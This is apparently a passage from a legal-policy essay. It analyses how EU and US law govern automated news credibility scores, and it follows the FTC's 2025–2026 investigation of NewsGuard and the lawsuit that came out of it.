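The Digital Services Act matters more when a score changes the ranking or visibility of articles. Its main duties apply to platforms that store and spread what users post. A newspaper publishing its own articles isn't such a platform, and an extension that only displays scores probably isn't either. An extension could therefore hide every flagged link in a reader's search results without having to give the exile site an explanation under this law.

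A platform that uses the score to order its feed must describe in its terms and conditions the main factors behind the ranking and any options users have to change them. If it demotes the march report for breaking its rules on false news, it must tell the holder of the account that posted it why, and whether software was involved. The account holder can then complain free of charge, and software alone can't decide the complaint. Small companies are exempt from the rules on ranking and complaints but must still give reasons.

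The duty to give reasons covers only restrictions on content that is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, which leaves a gap. A platform whose terms don't ban unreliable news could give low-scoring articles less weight and argue that it has restricted nothing. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a flag that leaves an article's ranking unchanged. The provision on reasons doesn't mention labels, but the Commission's public database of statements of reasons has a category for labelled content.

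Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and media freedom. False news can be such a risk, which gives these platforms a legal reason to consider scoring news. Wrongly demoting accurate news can also be a risk, so they also have a legal reason to worry about scores that wrongly flag it.

The European Media Freedom Act gives publishers some protection against these platforms. A news organisation can declare to the platform that it is editorially independent, follows recognised rules and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review. Before restricting the visibility of the organisation's content for breaking the platform's terms, the platform must normally send reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. The exile site might qualify if it is based in the EU, and it wouldn't have to name its reporters. But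 this right doesn't apply when the platform acts to reduce the risks covered by the Digital Services Act, and a platform might well say it is doing that when it demotes supposed disinformation.

#### The voluntary code

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation is the only one of these texts that addresses credibility ratings directly. It became part of the Digital Services Act's framework in July 2025, but companies choose whether to sign and which commitments to accept. One commitment is to give users access to "indicators of trustworthiness" for news sources. Signatories that produce these indicators promise to apply published criteria equally to every source, stay apolitical, allow independent audits and let publishers comment before making an assessment public.

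Those promises come close to a good correction procedure. But they apply to sources rather than single articles, they don't bind an extension whose maker never signed them, and they don't include an error rate.

### Journalists scored by name

EU data protection law applies to all three operators if they score people. The General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling to include automated evaluation of a person's "reliability", which is what a score for a named journalist is meant to measure. The operator needs a legal basis, usually a legitimate interest that the journalist's interests don't override. It normally has to inform the journalist within a month, and it has to answer requests for access, correct inaccurate data and consider objections.

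Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores could extend these duties. In 2023 the court held that calculating a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on the result. In 2025 it held that a person affected by such a decision must get an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually used, and that a formula isn't enough. If editors turned down reporters because of the reporters' automatic scores, the company producing the scores might have to explain each score. Scoring political leaning is even riskier, because the regulation gives special protection to data about political opinions.

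An operator's best defence would be that scoring is journalism. EU countries must make exemptions for journalism where free expression requires them, and the court interprets journalism broadly. But the exemptions differ by country, and it is unclear whether an automatic score would qualify.

An operator can also create a score for a journalist unintentionally, by averaging the scores of each author's articles. This would be dangerous for the exile site, because software that grouped its unsigned articles by writing style would create the record of authorship that the site omits bylines to prevent.

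The AI Act prohibits social scoring of people that leads to unjustified treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated setting. A score shown beside a journalist's articles probably falls outside the ban, but a landlord who used it to reject the journalist as a tenant might violate it.

| Operator | What it must do in the EU | What it must do in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper scoring its own pages | Label AI-written explanations, unless the editorial exception applies | Make no deceptive claims about the score |
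| Browser extension | Mark generated text for machines and probably label it for readers | The same |
| Very large platform | Do the same for text it generates; disclose the main ranking factors; give reasons and hear complaints about demotions; warn declared news organisations first | The same |

### What American law can require

No US federal law requires any of the three operators to disclose that software made a score, how the software works or how often it is wrong. Federal law does forbid deceptive advertising. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test on general text had found it 53% accurate. A news scorer advertised as "90% accurate" because it did well on old, famous falsehoods could face a similar complaint.

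A published rating generally counts as speech because, like a book review, it expresses a judgement about other people's work. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated platforms' choices about which posts to show as expression, and rejected the idea that the government may adjust private speech to achieve a better balance. The judge in the Consortium News case compared NewsGuard's rating system to a newspaper's editorial section. A rating doesn't have to be fair to be protected. Courts haven't settled whether a program's output is speech, so the protection is less certain for an automatic score, even though people choose the criteria and the threshold for a flag.

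Freedom of speech includes some freedom not to speak, which limits what a state can make an operator disclose. States have the most power to require disclosure of plain facts about a product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), they can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

Courts have been stricter about laws that compel speech from publishers or on contested subjects. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers that had criticised them. In 2019 a federal appeals court stopped Maryland from making news sites publish details of the political advertisements they carried. In 2024 another federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required large social media companies to report how they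 defined and handled categories such as disinformation, because the companies would have to express opinions on controversial questions.

The table applies these cases to credibility scores. The outcomes are predictions, since the cases concerned other kinds of speech.

| What a state might require | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| A line saying that software made the score | Best chance of surviving |
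| The number of flags tested and how many were right under the operator's own definition | Possible for a commercial extension, harder for a newspaper |
| A list of payments from rated outlets | Possible for an extension, harder for a newspaper |
| An account of what the operator considers disinformation | Doubtful |
| The publisher's reply beside the score | Very unlikely for a newspaper, doubtful for others |

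In the US, much of the worked notice and the correction procedure will therefore probably have to remain voluntary.

### The FTC and NewsGuard

The most important American dispute about a rater's records arose under competition law. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He became chairman in January 2025, and on 20 May the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena.

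The demand contained 31 requests about NewsGuard's ratings, methods, customers, communications and finances, going back to 2018, the year the company began. By January 2026, NewsGuard had supplied 41,183 pages and met with FTC staff about ten times. The staff then narrowed the demand to five requests.

Meanwhile, the FTC was reviewing the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG), into what would be the world's largest buyer of advertising. In June 2025 it approved the merger on condition that the new company did not steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax, which has a low NewsGuard score, objected that this would still allow Omnicom to use NewsGuard. In September the FTC widened the definition of such viewpoints to include opinions on whether news reports are true and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

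Under that definition, a mark given to a site for correcting errors or disclosing its owner counts as a judgement about politics. NewsGuard's ratings consist of such marks, although neither the June nor the September version named NewsGuard.

#### NewsGuard's case

NewsGuard sued in February 2026. It argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the FTC was punishing it for ratings that Ferguson considered biased against conservatives, and that the government may not punish it for its ratings even if they are biased. It quotes Ferguson saying in April 2025 that regulators can investigate, "can cost you a lot of money", and make obedience the path of least resistance. NewsGuard treats this as a description of the FTC's plan.

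NewsGuard also argues in its complaint that the investigation made little sense as competition enforcement. It says it had less than 0.1% of the market for tools that keep advertisements off unsuitable sites, and that the FTC never specified what violation it suspected. Its legal costs had approached 30% of its revenue from that business. One long-standing client had decided not to renew after the merger order, citing a need for caution.

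NewsGuard's argument about the merger condition relies on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing a speaker the officials dislike. A New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to stop working with the gun-rights group, and some had agreed to do so in settlements. NewsGuard compares Omnicom to those insurers.

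#### The FTC's reasons

On 6 March 2026, the FTC rejected NewsGuard's request to cancel the demand. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson explained that the agency was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers to coordinate a boycott. NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients with demands still outstanding, and another recipient had faced 29 requests. According to the order, Ferguson's earlier statements set out enforcement priorities and did not show a wish to retaliate.

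In Ferguson, the court also found no sign that the demand had deterred NewsGuard from speaking. Every investigation costs money, and NewsGuard would face no penalty for refusing unless a court ordered it to comply. The court doubted that a retaliatory investigation can violate the First Amendment, except perhaps in extraordinary circumstances. It also rejected NewsGuard's claim to a journalist's privilege because the company sells its ratings under private contracts and doesn't publish them to the general public.

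The collusion argument is the strongest. Competing agencies that agree to boycott a publisher may break competition law even if the list they use is protected speech. A small rater could supply that list, so NewsGuard's tiny market share doesn't rule out a violation. But the merger condition goes beyond such agreements, because it restricts how a single agency group may use ratings.

The argument about private contracts is weaker. Anyone can subscribe to NewsGuard's extension, and many newspapers also charge their readers. Continued publication doesn't prove that the demand had no effect, because a rater can keep publishing but become more cautious about whom it marks down. The way the FTC reached its decision is also uncomfortable, because Ferguson wrote the ruling on whether his own statements showed retaliation, and the only other commissioner, Mark Meador, had recused himself.

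NewsGuard also overstates some points. In its complaint, it objects to a demand for the names of all its subscribers, but according to the FTC's ruling, the staff had already excluded individual customers. It also calls the merger condition an absolute ban, but the FTC has since described materially identical terms as allowing agencies to use such ratings when an advertiser explicitly asks for them.

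#### Withdrawal of the demand and the appeal

On 15 April 2026 the FTC (2026) and a group of states took action against the largest advertising agencies for alleged collusion. Three of them, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, settled on terms like Omnicom's. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard the next day, telling the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind it.

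The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, celebrated the withdrawal but noted that the restrictions on agencies remained. The settlements may matter more to NewsGuard's advertising business than the withdrawal, because they extended the restriction from one group to four. In June a fifth group, Havas, settled on undisclosed terms. MediaPost (2026) described Havas as the last of the big agency companies to settle.

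Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the lawsuit continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. She left open whether the FTC had retaliated and allowed NewsGuard to ask again. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued against the merger condition before the federal appeals court in Washington on 6 October, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that the judges questioned the lawyer about what harm the company had suffered. By early December no ruling had appeared, so the lawsuit and the restrictions on agencies continue.

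Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, has fared better against the FTC than NewsGuard, which received a demand on the same day. In August 2025, a judge found that the demand to Media Matters was probably retaliation and issued an injunction. The appeals court voted two to one to leave the injunction in place, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment. At a hearing in April 2026, an FTC lawyer argued that Media Matters had caused much of its own harm by publicly challenging a confidential demand. Judge Patricia Millett objected, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026). Media Matters could point to a specific article as the cause of the demand, whereas the FTC faults NewsGuard for not naming a particular rating or report.

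### When a demand for openness becomes a punishment

A good rater should publish some of what the FTC wanted from NewsGuard anyway. In its narrowed demand, the FTC still asked for every outlet rated, each rating over time, and how the company had developed its methods. The worked notice offers auditors much the same information. The list of documents requested therefore can't show whether a demand is meant to inform the public or to punish a rater for its judgements.

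The cost of answering an investigation can punish a company, whatever the official's motive. A company with a few employees couldn't answer 31 requests covering eight years. It might save money by raising the scores of outlets with powerful friends, and readers would never know. An official who wanted that result wouldn't have to win in court or even finish the investigation.

EU law also leaves room for political misuse. The European Commission can demand data and explanations of algorithms from very large platforms and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A future Commission, or a national authority with similar powers over smaller companies, could use those powers against a scorer that kept flagging outlets friendly to it.

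A law could reduce this risk by requiring every scorer above a fixed size to disclose the same short list of facts, such as its test results, the payments it receives from rated outlets and the number of scores it has reversed. Internal emails and customers' names would stay private unless a court found specific evidence of wrongdoing. The regulator could fine a scorer for inventing an error rate but would have no power over the scores.

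The law would also have to let operators choose their own reference ratings, as long as they name them. If the government chose the ratings, it could declare the state agency's report of no arrests reliable and the exile site's report of forty arrests false, and then fine every operator whose scores disagreed.
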